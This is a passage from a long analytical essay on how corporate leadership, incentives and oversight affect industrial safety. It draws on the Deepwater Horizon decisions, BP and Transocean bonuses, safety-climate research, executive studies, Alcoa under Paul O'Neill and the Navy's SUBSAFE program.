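| Removing mud from the pipe between the rig and the seabed before setting an upper cement plug | BP onshore | Unclear |
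| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | BP onshore, with the regulator's approval | Unclear |
| Not installing other barriers in the well | BP onshore | Yes |
| Not running more tests after the odd pressure readings | BP on the rig, perhaps with Transocean | Yes |
| Doing other jobs while replacing the mud, which made the flow harder to monitor | Transocean on the rig, perhaps with BP | Yes |

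The Commission found no sign that any of the nine decisions had gone through a systematic risk analysis, outside review or management of change. Only the depth of the plug was listed with a regulator's approval. Federal rules normally required such a plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. An official at the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's deeper plug in less than 90 minutes.

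The other decisions therefore did not need approval from anyone at BP whose job was independent of cost and schedule. During drilling, John Guide, the wells team leader in Houston, largely decided whether to do a formal risk analysis. His 2009 evaluation praised him for having "championed the every dollar counts culture" and measured his safety performance by recordable injuries. The same year, his supervisor wrote that he needed to bring safety performance up to the level of drilling performance. BP managers could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000, based partly on such evaluations.

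The dispute over centralizers shows how this worked. Jesse Gagliano, an engineer at Halliburton, BP's cementing contractor, recommended more centralizers than the rig had. Gregg Walz, BP's engineering team leader, pointed out that flying more to the rig would not increase costs. Guide objected that the extra centralizers might catch in the hole and would take ten hours to install, and he decided to run the casing with six instead of 21. A BP engineer conceded in an email that the cement might need repair but wrote, "who cares, it's done, end of story".

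At $533,000 a day for the rig, a ten-hour delay would have cost about $222,000, less than 0.2 percent of the more than $142 million BP had already spent on the well. BP had planned to spend $96 million, and the well was at least 38 days behind schedule. Guide's worry about the centralizers catching was a real technical concern. The court did not include the shortage of centralizers among the negligent acts that caused the blowout, so the episode is better evidence of who had the final say than of what went wrong with the cement.

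### Permission to stop and the need for approval

At the start of April, BP separated the reporting lines of its drilling engineers and operations staff. In principle, this could give engineers a manager who did not depend on the rig's schedule. But the lowest-level manager with authority over both groups was Pat O'Bryan, head of drilling and completions in the Gulf, whose performance contract included drilling efficiency.

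In practice, the change left people unsure who was in charge. On April 17 Guide wrote to his new superior, David Sims, that last-minute changes had brought the well site leaders to "their wits end" and that they felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants". He asked, "What is my authority?" Sims told him to stay positive and said that Guide could decide purely operational matters, while more senior managers would settle engineering disputes. Sims later said he had read the message as temporary frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support that reading. Bartlit's team still saw no reason why BP could not have paused the job until its planning caught up.

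BP employees had the authority to stop work on paper. In its code of conduct, BP committed to stopping work over safety concerns and promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who did so in good faith. But this authority helps only when someone recognizes the danger. The well site leaders believed they had an explanation for the pressure, so they had no reason to stop work.

BP had no clear policy requiring well site leaders to call Houston about a confusing pressure test. When commissioners asked about one, Mark Bly, who had led BP's investigation, described such calls as "the behavior that we expect from people". A rule requiring well site leaders to get approval before continuing would have applied whether or not they were worried. BP also had a room in Houston with live data from the well, but no policy requiring anyone to watch the screens. It later required a call to shore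 for these pressure tests.

BP also replaced a well site leader without a management-of-change review, which its guidelines called for when someone with special knowledge left a project. Bob Kaluza, the second well site leader, had come from another BP rig to replace a man who was leaving for training. Kaluza had never been a well site leader on the Deepwater Horizon.

### The executives on the rig

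Expert help was available on the rig as well as in Houston. O'Bryan and Sims, both engineers, were aboard during the pressure test, touring the rig with Transocean managers. The visit was partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time accident.

Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who studied safety bonuses, later examined the tour and found that the visitors had paid attention to slips, falls and safety harnesses but had not looked closely at how the crew was controlling the well. They passed through the drilling control room while the crew was discussing the test. Harnesses do save lives, but the visitors could also have asked what result the crew expected from the test and what it had seen, even though a manager on a short visit may reasonably avoid interfering in a job that others are running.

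The well site leaders did not ask O'Bryan or Sims for a second opinion. Less than a week after the explosion, Kaluza described the bladder effect in an email. A colleague forwarded it to O'Bryan, who replied with several hundred question marks. Bartlit's team concluded that events would probably have turned out differently if Kaluza had raised the theory with O'Bryan on the rig. This conclusion relies on hindsight, but BP's managers agreed that they would have insisted on more testing.

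### Four judgments of the same well

Official and company investigators reached conclusions that appear to conflict. On November 8, 2010, Bartlit told a public hearing that his team had found no case in which "a human being made a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety" (UPI, 2010). Critics pointed out that his law firm had represented Halliburton. Within days, he clarified that money might have had some influence, according to ProPublica's *Spill Panel Driven by Compulsion to Finish Well*.

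BP's own *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report*, published that September, described a chain of equipment failures and misjudgments involving several companies. BP's investigators agreed that the team should have run a cement evaluation log or found another way to check the cement. They concentrated on what happened at the well and said little about how BP's budgets, bonuses and senior managers might have affected it.

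In January 2011 the National Commission traced the blowout to management failures at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, and to weak regulation. It could not say whether anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame For BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011) reported that the commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, based his conclusion on the pattern of errors. In his full report the next month, Bartlit went further than he had at the hearing, calling it a "reasonable inference" that cost and time overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not, though nearly all the staff had denied feeling extra pressure.

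In September 2014 Barbier ruled that BP's exploration subsidiary had been grossly negligent. He assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. He found that three of BP's decisions were "profit-driven": drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, skipping the cement evaluation log and using the leftover material. That November he denied BP's request for a new trial or amended findings, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) recorded in a later ruling.

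The judgments differ partly because they address different questions. Bartlit asked whether anyone had knowingly chosen money over safety. An engineer who skips a cement evaluation log because the crew will run a pressure test anyway saves money without seeing a tradeoff with safety. If a well site leader then misreads the test, neither check protects the well. BP's engineers had orders to reduce drilling time, so they had reason to regard a second check as waste.

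Recklessness in law does not require a conscious trade-off either. Under the definition Barbier used, a person can be reckless if they know the relevant facts but fail to appreciate a high risk that a reasonable person would see. His main example was the pressure test. Vidrine knew the readings, and repeating the test would have cost very little compared with the harm it might prevent. Barbier did not need to show that Vidrine was trying to save money.

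Barbier also found that BP's negligent acts, taken together, showed "a conscious disregard of known risks", a stronger conclusion than any in Bartlit's statement at the hearing. Barbier had heard weeks of trial testimony, while the Commission had no power to compel witnesses.

Barbier was also easier on BP's management than the Commission was. He found that its process safety system had not been shown to be defective, that the reckless conduct did not come from corporate policy, and that the parent company was not liable under maritime law. The Commission asked what better management would have prevented, which is a broader question than who was legally at fault. BP could be at fault in this broader sense even if no executive ordered a reckless act, because it had left the choice between speed and caution to people it judged on speed.

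### BP and Transocean after the blowout

Bob Dudley announced a new safety division shortly before he succeeded Hayward in October 2010. McIntyre (2010) observed in *BP's Dudley Makes Safety Pledge With Few Specifics* that the public had reason to be skeptical because Hayward had made similar promises. But Dudley's plan addressed the gap at Macondo more directly. BP placed safety staff in its operating businesses but had them report to the central division instead of local managers, and it gave the division power to intervene in technical work. The division could therefore challenge a wells team leader without going through managers responsible for the drilling schedule.

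Dudley also announced that employees' bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 would depend only on safety, compliance and the control of operating risk. This removed the competing reward for cutting costs, but BP soon returned to bonuses that combined safety with other goals. In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and to accept an outside monitor of process safety in its Gulf drilling.

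Transocean's executive bonuses for 2010 show how rewarding safety can go wrong. Nine of the 11 workers killed in the Deepwater Horizon disaster were Transocean employees, yet the company's 2011 statement to shareholders called 2010 the "best year in safety performance" in its history. It awarded its executives bonuses partly on that basis. The company had measured safety by the rate of recordable incidents and their potential severity. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

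Such a result is possible because a few deaths barely change a large company's incident rate. In a hypothetical company with 18,000 full-time workers, nine deaths add only 0.05 incidents per 100 workers, even if the company counts every death. A modest fall in sprains and cuts elsewhere can more than offset that. Transocean's directors knew about the explosion and could have overridden the formula, but they awarded the bonuses anyway.

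### The Toledo refinery fire

On September 20, 2022, a fire at a BP-run refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two BP employees, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. In the Baker Panel's survey 16 years earlier, Toledo's operators had doubted their managers' commitment to process safety even more than Texas City's operators had.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, had overflowed from a tower into the refinery's fuel gas system. The brothers were draining it from a vessel when the vapor ignited. As at Texas City in 2005, a tower had taken in more liquid than it could safely hold. Control room operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, far too many to assess individually.

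The Board's findings show that some of the old weaknesses had survived at this refinery, including poor protection against overfilling and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. The Board also criticized the refinery for keeping the unit running as the problems spread, although its staff had the authority to stop work. One fire is not enough to show that BP's reforms after 2010 failed, because major accidents are rare and nobody can count the ones the reforms prevented.

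## What studies of many workplaces find

Investigators documented Texas City, Upper Big Branch and Macondo so fully because people died there. A refinery that runs safely rarely has 30,000 of its internal documents reviewed. These cases therefore can't show how often companies cut maintenance, or reward output above safety, without a fatal accident.

To illustrate this selection bias, suppose that ten of an industry's 1,000 refineries explode, and that eight of those ten had cut their budgets. An investigator who studied only the explosions might blame the cuts. But if 800 refineries had made similar cuts and 200 had not, 1 percent of each group exploded, and the cuts made no difference. If only 200 had made cuts, 4 percent of those exploded, compared with 0.25 percent of the rest. The investigator can't tell these situations apart without looking at refineries that did not explode.

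Studies of many ordinary workplaces avoid this bias, though they have weaknesses of their own.

### Supervisors and safe behavior

Zohar and Luria tested their theory of safety climate on 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized plants that made metal, food, plastics or chemicals. The workers anonymously rated the priority that top managers and their own supervisors gave to safety. Over the next three months, observers checked each group seven times at random and recorded how much of its behavior was safe. An inspector also audited each plant's protection against hazards such as fire and toxic substances.

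Groups that rated their supervisors higher behaved more safely, with a correlation of 0.38. Plants whose workers rated top managers higher did better in the audits, with a correlation of 0.46. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 14 percent for the first pair and 21 percent for the second.

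The finding that company-level climate affects behavior only through the work group comes from comparing company-level and group-level climate. Company-level climate alone accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in groups' behavior, and both levels together accounted for 19 percent. The study design partly produces this result, because all the groups in a plant share one company-level score, which cannot account for differences between crews in the same plant.

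Some groups had a safety climate that differed greatly from their company's. In 84 percent of these groups, the supervisor gave safety a higher priority than top managers did. Zohar and Luria suggest that top managers may tolerate such supervisors as long as production doesn't fall too much. At Upper Big Branch, Brian Collins was suspended over an hour's lost production.

This study's main strength is that independent observers judged the workers' behavior. But the plants had agreed to take part, so their managers may have cared more about safety than most. The researchers also surveyed workers only once and did not count injuries.

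Halbesleben and colleagues surveyed 658 nurses at four hospitals in the American Midwest three times, six months apart. The nurses rated whether their head nurse lived up to stated safety values and listed their own recent injuries. Those who gave higher ratings in the first survey reported somewhat fewer injuries a year later. The correlation was −0.19, which accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. Nurses with more consistent head nurses took fewer shortcuts around safety procedures and felt freer to speak up. In the researchers' statistical model, these two differences accounted for the lower injury rate.

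The nurses also said which injuries they had reported to the hospital. The average share was between 60 and 71 percent, depending on the survey, and it was slightly higher under head nurses with more behavioral integrity. A good leader can therefore make a workplace safer without improving its injury record. For example, if injuries fell from 100 to 85 while the share reported rose from 60 to 71 percent, the hospital would still record about 60.

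The same nurses rated the leader and reported the outcome, which weakens this study. A nurse with a back injury may judge the head nurse more harshly because of it. The hospitals' confidentiality rules also kept the researchers from learning which nurses shared a head nurse. There were only about 50 head nurses, so the 658 answers hold less information than 658 independent answers would.

The same problem affects research on leaders' motives. *A Culture That Cares* (Anna, 2025), written by a safety practitioner, describes a 2022 study in which Fruhen and colleagues asked workers why they thought their leaders supported safety. Only workers who thought their leader genuinely cared reported following safety rules more and taking part in safety activities more. Those who thought the leader wanted to meet targets or save money reported doing both less. But workers who like their boss may describe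 both the boss's motives and their own conduct generously.

### Whether climate comes before accidents

A poor safety climate may cause accidents, but accidents may also convince workers that managers don't care. The Telos consultants, for example, surveyed workers at the Texas City refinery in late 2004, after accidents that year had killed three workers. Those deaths may have caused some of the distrust the consultants found.

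Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, examined this question in process safety, so their study is especially relevant to refineries. They used 7,728 survey responses from employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. Two of their 12 questions came from the Baker Panel's survey of BP's refineries. They compared the answers with company records of fires, explosions, property damage and environmental releases in the year before and the year after the survey.

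Sites where employees thought routine housekeeping was good had fewer minor fires and explosions, both in the next year (a correlation of −0.44) and in the previous year (−0.40). For prompt correction of safety problems, the correlations were −0.34 for the next year and −0.35 for the previous year. Safety climate was thus about as closely related to past incidents as to future ones. Payne and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which the relationship with past incidents was slightly stronger.

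These results are less secure than they look. The researchers calculated 288 correlations and found 15 that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 14 at the usual threshold. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because all 15 were in the expected direction and 14 of them concerned housekeeping or prompt correction. The incident figures also appear to be plain counts, in which case large sites would have more incidents whatever their climate.

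Incidents were unrelated to whether employees thought operators had the power to shut down equipment when a safety device failed. Payne and colleagues suggest that workers felt they had this power at so many sites that the question could not separate safer sites from more dangerous ones. But their figures show more variation between sites on this question than on housekeeping. Workers may instead have believed they had this power but not used it when it was needed, as happened on the Deepwater Horizon. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

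Larger reviews support a link between safety climate and accidents. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) cites four meta-analyses published from 2009 to 2011 and concludes from them that safety climate predicts safe behavior and injuries at least as well as any other known indicator, including unguarded physical hazards. Anna cites a 2022 review of 162 studies by Syed-Yahya and colleagues, who concluded that climate directly affects safety performance. Pooling studies reduces the role of chance but does not remove a bias they share. If most of them asked workers about past accidents, the pooled result can't establish whether the climate or the accidents came first.

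### An experiment with supervisors

A randomized experiment can settle which factor causes the other, because the researcher decides who receives the treatment. Zohar and Polachek ran one at a heavy manufacturing company that built sections of large metal structures. They had searched the main research databases and found no peer-reviewed study of an attempt to improve an organization's climate.

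The company had 26 work teams. The researchers randomly assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to a control group, with one substitution because a supervisor near retirement declined to take part. Students telephoned seven to nine workers from each team at random times and asked about their last conversation with their supervisor. The workers rated how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor.

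Each supervisor in the feedback group then saw a bar chart of the team's ratings in a meeting of 30 to 45 minutes and chose a goal for each of the three topics. The graduate students who ran the meetings had about an hour's training and gave no advice on what goals to set. A second round of calls and meetings followed six weeks later. Supervisors in the control group saw their ratings only after the project ended.

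Workers completed questionnaires roughly two months before and after the program. Two outside consultants audited each team's protection against hazards at the same times, without knowing which supervisors had received feedback.

| Measure | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in conversations (first and second calls, up to 3) | 1.84 to 2.78 | 1.68 to 1.89 |
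| Importance of speed in conversations (first and second calls, up to 3) | 2.27 to 1.41 | 2.38 to 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 |
| Workers' own account of their safe behavior (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 |
| Consultants' audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |

The audit scores are the most persuasive result. Workers who knew about the project might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but that would not have changed how the consultants scored the audit. The hazards on the audit list were also ones the teams themselves controlled.

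The experiment is evidence that what supervisors say can change conditions at work, even if nobody changes the budget or the pay plan. But workers also heard less about speed and reported a lighter workload, so the supervisors seem to have changed the priority itself rather than just adding safety slogans to their usual instructions. The feedback was also a mechanism for change, since it gave supervisors a measure of what their workers had heard. The manager of the manufacturing division, to whom all the supervisors reported, had also announced the project and supported it.

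Zohar and Polachek studied only one company and did not measure injuries or output. Without output figures, it is unclear how much production the company gave up, if any, and whether its managers would have accepted a large loss. The researchers had planned to return after a year, but they had to cancel the visit when the company changed owners.

### Pressure from the stock market

The experiment changed what supervisors asked for, but financial pressure usually starts at the top of a company. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied one source of this pressure, stock analysts' earnings forecasts. A company's share price can fall sharply if it misses a forecast by even a cent, so managers have reason to cut spending or push for output when they expect earnings to be close to the forecast.

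Caskey and Ozel matched more than 35,000 annual injury reports, which factories, warehouses and other sites had sent to OSHA from 2002 to 2011, with the finances of the 868 companies that owned the sites. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, and 3.69 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

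After adjusting for other differences, the researchers put the increase at 5 to 15 percent. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), their own summary, puts it at about 12 percent. Among companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where output per employee was higher and where discretionary spending had fallen. Discretionary spending is only a rough proxy for safety spending, which companies don't publish.

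The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. Unions negotiate and enforce safety rules, and governments may refuse to hire contractors with poor safety records. In each setting, someone outside management makes injuries more expensive for the company. This is some of the best statistical evidence that such mechanisms work even when executives are under pressure, although unionized companies may also differ in other ways.

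The link between just meeting forecasts and higher injury rates may not be causal, however, because a badly run company might both struggle to reach its targets and injure more workers. The injury figures also came from the employers, and some employers underreport, as Massey did.

Other researchers have found similar effects. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), whose work UCLA Anderson Review summarizes, found higher injury rates at companies that were short of cash or had taken on more debt. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied how easily managers could travel from headquarters to a company's other sites. Easier travel was normally associated with fewer workplace violations, but with more when the company was under pressure to meet a forecast. Visiting executives may therefore pass on whatever headquarters is prioritizing that quarter.

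Investors' attention can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak and unions are rare. Managers at these companies were more likely to discuss safety in earnings calls. The two findings on analysts are compatible, because an analyst can monitor a company's safety record and still publish a forecast that its managers strain to meet.

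### Chief executives

Few researchers have studied chief executives directly. Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, proposed that a chief executive influences injuries through the top management team and then the supervisors. According to ISHN's *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries*, they collected data from 2,714 employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 top managers in 54 organizations, and the results supported this indirect route. Zohar and Luria found a similar route in factories.

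WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *SK Leadership Charter Project Final Report* (2013) covers organizations in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. Senior managers rated the top leader's commitment to safety, and employees reported their own behavior and injuries, so no single person supplied both sides of the comparison. Organizations whose leaders were rated more committed had fewer lost-time injuries. But senior managers who knew that injuries were low may have rated their leader higher for that reason.

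More recent work uses executives' backgrounds in place of ratings. In February 2026, researchers writing in Claims Journal described a study of more than 500 chief executives of large US companies. They identified the counties where each executive had lived between the ages of five and 15, and which of those counties had suffered severe natural disasters. Companies whose chief executives had grown up amid the worst disasters reported about 24 percent fewer injuries than comparable companies. These companies were also more likely to invest in safety programs and reduce excessive workloads. The researchers suggest that such childhoods foster empathy and responsibility for others.

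The difference was largest where the chief executive had more power over the board, where the company was under pressure to meet earnings targets, and where unions were weak. If the researchers' explanation is right, a leader's character, whether caring or indifferent, matters most where other people have the least power to constrain the leader.

Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025), in *Leading safely*, found injury rates 12.7 percent lower under chief executives who had worked in several roles and industries. They also describe two such executives with very different safety records. Honeywell, an industrial company, won recognition for safety under David Cote, while SpaceX has faced scrutiny over its injuries under Elon Musk.

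Zhang and colleagues review several other studies of executives. Some kinds of share-based pay may encourage safety violations. Executives have more reason to favor safety when the company owes them pensions or other deferred pay that they could lose if it failed. Workplaces tend to be less safe under overconfident chief executives and safer under greedy ones, apparently because greedy executives want to avoid the harm accidents do to the company's finances and reputation. An executive may thus protect workers out of self-interest, as when an insincere leader runs a company whose safety mechanisms work.

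There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The studies of childhood disasters and broad careers both cover 2002 to 2011, the same years as Caskey and Ozel's, because OSHA's program for collecting the data lost its funding. If researchers tested 20 unrelated traits that had no real effect on injuries, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one would look statistically significant. A board that cares about safety may also prefer a certain kind of chief executive. None of these studies tests whether a chief executive's public statements about safety predict injuries.

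A broader review, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), concludes that senior managers can improve safety through strategic direction, visible engagement, systematic oversight and a positive safety culture. Of these, only strategic direction and visible engagement could consist mainly of words.

Executives may also misjudge how safe their own companies are. ISHN, a trade magazine, described a telephone survey of 404 senior executives that the journal *Professional Safety* published in March 2007. In the survey, 65.9 percent thought their company was safer than others in its industry, and 5.8 percent thought it was less safe. Almost half of the executives surveyed were chief financial officers, and many based their view on injury counts or the cost of workers' compensation.

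A gap of 66 to 6 percent is hard to explain without some optimism, and the executives relied on the kind of figures that had reassured BP's leaders about Texas City. Still, these answers don't prove that the executives were wrong. If a few companies have terrible records, most of the others are better than average, and safer companies may have been more willing to take part.

### From injuries to catastrophes

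Most of this research concerns supervisors and injuries because there are many of both. One plant may have dozens of supervisors, and a researcher can compare them under the same owner, equipment and local law. A company has only one chief executive at a time, so a study of chief executives needs many companies, which differ in all these respects.

Catastrophes are even harder to study. Payne and colleagues left out the most serious class of incident, which included incidents with property damage above $150,000, because there were too few cases to analyze. The fire at Texas City in March 2004 did 200 times that much damage. If each of their 62 sites had a 1-in-100 chance of a major explosion every year, the researchers would have needed about 16 years to observe ten explosions. By then, most of the managers employees had rated would have left.

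The findings on injuries plausibly apply to explosions too. Caskey and Ozel point to heavier workloads and lower spending as causes, and both were present at Texas City. Supervisors there also had to choose between keeping to a schedule and making a repair. Pressure that leads people to skip precautions for their own safety may also lead them to skip precautions that protect the whole plant.

The main objection to applying these findings to catastrophes is that managers get quicker feedback from injuries. A company that pushes its workers too hard will see more of them hurt within months and can change course, but it may neglect its relief valves for years without seeing anything unusual. The statistical studies support the view that leaders' priorities reach workers through supervisors, workloads and spending, but they can't be used to estimate how much a better chief executive would reduce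 the risk of a catastrophe.

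## What a leader's sincerity adds

Studies of many workplaces can't isolate the effect of sincerity, because nobody can measure what hundreds of executives believe. Individual cases can help separate a leader's belief from the mechanisms for acting on it. At BP's Texas City refinery, a manager who seems to have cared about safety lacked the money to act on that concern. At the aluminum producer Alcoa, a chief executive built the mechanisms himself. The US Navy certifies its submarines by a procedure that doesn't depend on any one officer's convictions. The chemical company DuPont was famous for its commitment to safety and had a large apparatus for carrying it out, but four of its workers died in a gas release in 2014.

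### The refinery leader at Texas City

Don Parus, who commissioned the Telos survey, ran the Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion. In November 2004 the refinery's leadership called all the site's supervisors to a meeting titled "Safety Reality". The presentation covered 30 years of accidents and included photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974 and a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work."

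Parus won back only part of the 2005 budget cut, and the Telos consultants saw that he lacked the resources to act on his commitment. They also observed that safety initiatives at the site had lasted no longer than the managers who started them.

Besides money, another obstacle was that Parus's own programs aimed mostly at workers' behavior. "Compliance Delivery" held workers to the site's rules, and "Just Culture" set out discipline for people who willfully broke them. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Parus increased punishment to create a "culture of discipline".

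These programs did not match the causes of the accidents. In September 2004, hot water and steam killed two workers who were opening a pipe. A closed valve hid the pressure behind it, and the pipe had no bleed valve to check for it. In a review of the accident, Parus said that the pump had been locked out according to established procedures and that nobody had broken a work rule. The next month, he still described the site's problem to BP's senior executives mainly as a casual attitude to rules.

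Shortage of money may explain part of this emphasis, since a manager who can't afford new hardware may well turn to discipline, which costs little. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the visiting chief executive of refining and marketing that they would rely on people and procedures instead of new hardware wherever possible. They acknowledged that this saved capital but left staff a "shrinking margin for human error".

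Better measures of safety take little effort to adopt. The refinery's "1,000 day goals", set in 2003, included recordable injuries from the start, but managers added the completion of process safety action items only in early 2005. By the end of 2004, the site had closed just 33 percent of the action items from its process safety investigations.

EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007) describes an internal review by BP executives and lawyers, which became public after a Texas judge ruled that it was not confidential. The reviewers found that Parus and three other managers had failed in their responsibilities "in significant ways", and advised BP to dismiss them. They placed John Manzoni, the chief executive of refining and marketing, one tier lower in blame, although they thought process safety had mattered less to him than commercial issues. BP was facing lawsuits over the explosion, so the ranking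 was hardly neutral. But it does show that a manager can warn his superiors, ask them for money and still be responsible for how he used his own authority.

### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

When Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa in 1987, its managers proudly told him that the company's lost-workday rate was 1.87, well below the industry average. Hicks (2025) recounts that he replied that it was not good enough. MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) describes Alcoa as struggling with safety at the time, but the figure supports Hicks's account of a company already ahead of its industry. Such a company was under little outside pressure to improve, which matters for judging O'Neill's motives.

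O'Neill set a goal of zero injuries at each of Alcoa's 342 facilities in 43 countries. To support this goal, Charles Duhigg recounts in *The Power of Habit* (2012), business unit presidents had to report any injury to O'Neill within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent a recurrence. O'Neill promoted only people who accepted this system. To meet the deadline, presidents had to hear about injuries almost at once from plant managers, who had to hear from supervisors. At BP, by contrast, the annual safety report to John Browne left out three deaths.

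*How Paul O'Neill Fought For Safety At Alcoa* (Burkus, 2020) describes an executive in Mexico who broke the rule by keeping an accident secret to preserve a rate of zero. O'Neill learned of it from a Benedictine nun, whose order had bought fifty Alcoa shares so that she could raise the matter at a shareholder meeting. He sent a team to investigate, and they concluded that the executive had most likely covered up the accident on purpose. Alcoa dismissed him two days later.

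The dismissal showed every other executive that hiding an injury was worse for a career than having one. But the goal of zero injuries had also given the dismissed executive his reason to hide the accident, and Alcoa's reporting system did not catch him. Other accidents may have gone unreported because no shareholder asked about them, and nobody knows how many.

ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001) reports that Alcoa's rate fell from 1.86 lost-workday cases per 100 workers in 1987 to 0.14 in February 2001, a drop of about 92 percent. O'Neill had stepped down as chief executive in 1999, so the low rate outlasted his time in that job, at least briefly.

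Injury rates were falling across American industry in the same years, but that trend is unlikely to explain all of Alcoa's improvement. If the trend alone had halved Alcoa's rate, to 0.93, a further fall of 85 percent would still need explaining. Some of that further fall may come from unreported injuries, or from giving injured workers light duties so that they lose no workdays. Much of the testimony also comes from admirers and colleagues. Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012), for example, features an interview with Bill O'Rourke, who spent more than 35 years at Alcoa and helped O'Neill carry out the changes.

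The larger limit is that lost workdays measure personal safety. They are evidence that O'Neill reduced injuries such as falls, burns and crushed hands, but not that he reduced the risk of catastrophes, such as the explosions that can occur when molten aluminum touches water. MIT Sloan Management Review gives one reason to think the benefits spread. To eliminate injuries, managers had to understand their manufacturing processes and control them tightly, and the same knowledge might prevent explosions.

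### The Navy's SUBSAFE program

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, with 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. At the time, he was in charge of the technical requirements of SUBSAFE, the safety program the Navy created after the loss.

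The *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, provided the testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of those joints were substandard, which implies more than 400 in the whole submarine. The Navy believes at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could have surfaced by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

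The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later, only to keep water out of a submarine and to let it recover if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. To certify work, the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, meaning signed records of materials, welds and tests. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, no matter who did it or how well.

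Three independent offices take part in each certification:

- The program manager, who oversees cost and schedule, assembles the evidence and presents it to the certifying official.
- The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The safety and quality assurance office audits the work.

The program manager must present the evidence with the other two offices in the room and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. In slides on the program, Rear Admiral Duryea calls this a "separation of powers" and gives cost and schedule pressure as one reason for so much checking. An admiral who privately thought the tests excessive would still need the other offices to agree. On BP's Macondo well, by contrast, most of the risky decisions needed no approval from outside the chain of people answerable for the schedule.

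Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certification. J. Clarke Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, counted 50 years without the loss of a certified submarine. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines between 1963 and Sullivan's testimony in 2003. The difference is too large to be chance, but submarine design and training also changed a lot after 1915, so the program probably accounts for only part of it.

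SUBSAFE has also decayed. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they were beginning to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had set up the independent safety and quality assurance office in 1985 to strengthen compliance. It also tries to renew people's fear. In mandatory annual training, staff watch a video about the *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. NAVSEA, the command that runs the program, holds a yearly remembrance for the crew. The Navy evidently thinks that the procedure, though independent of any one leader's belief, still depends on what thousands of people believe.

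Safety also depends on leaders' honesty. The Department of Justice's *Former metallurgist lab director pleads guilty to major fraud on USA* (2021) reports that Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at the steel supplier Bradken, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. Over 32 years she had falsified strength tests on steel parts destined for 30 submarines, and a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison, according to the department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). A system that relies on signed records for certification has little protection against false ones if nobody rechecks them.

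### DuPont and the deaths at La Porte

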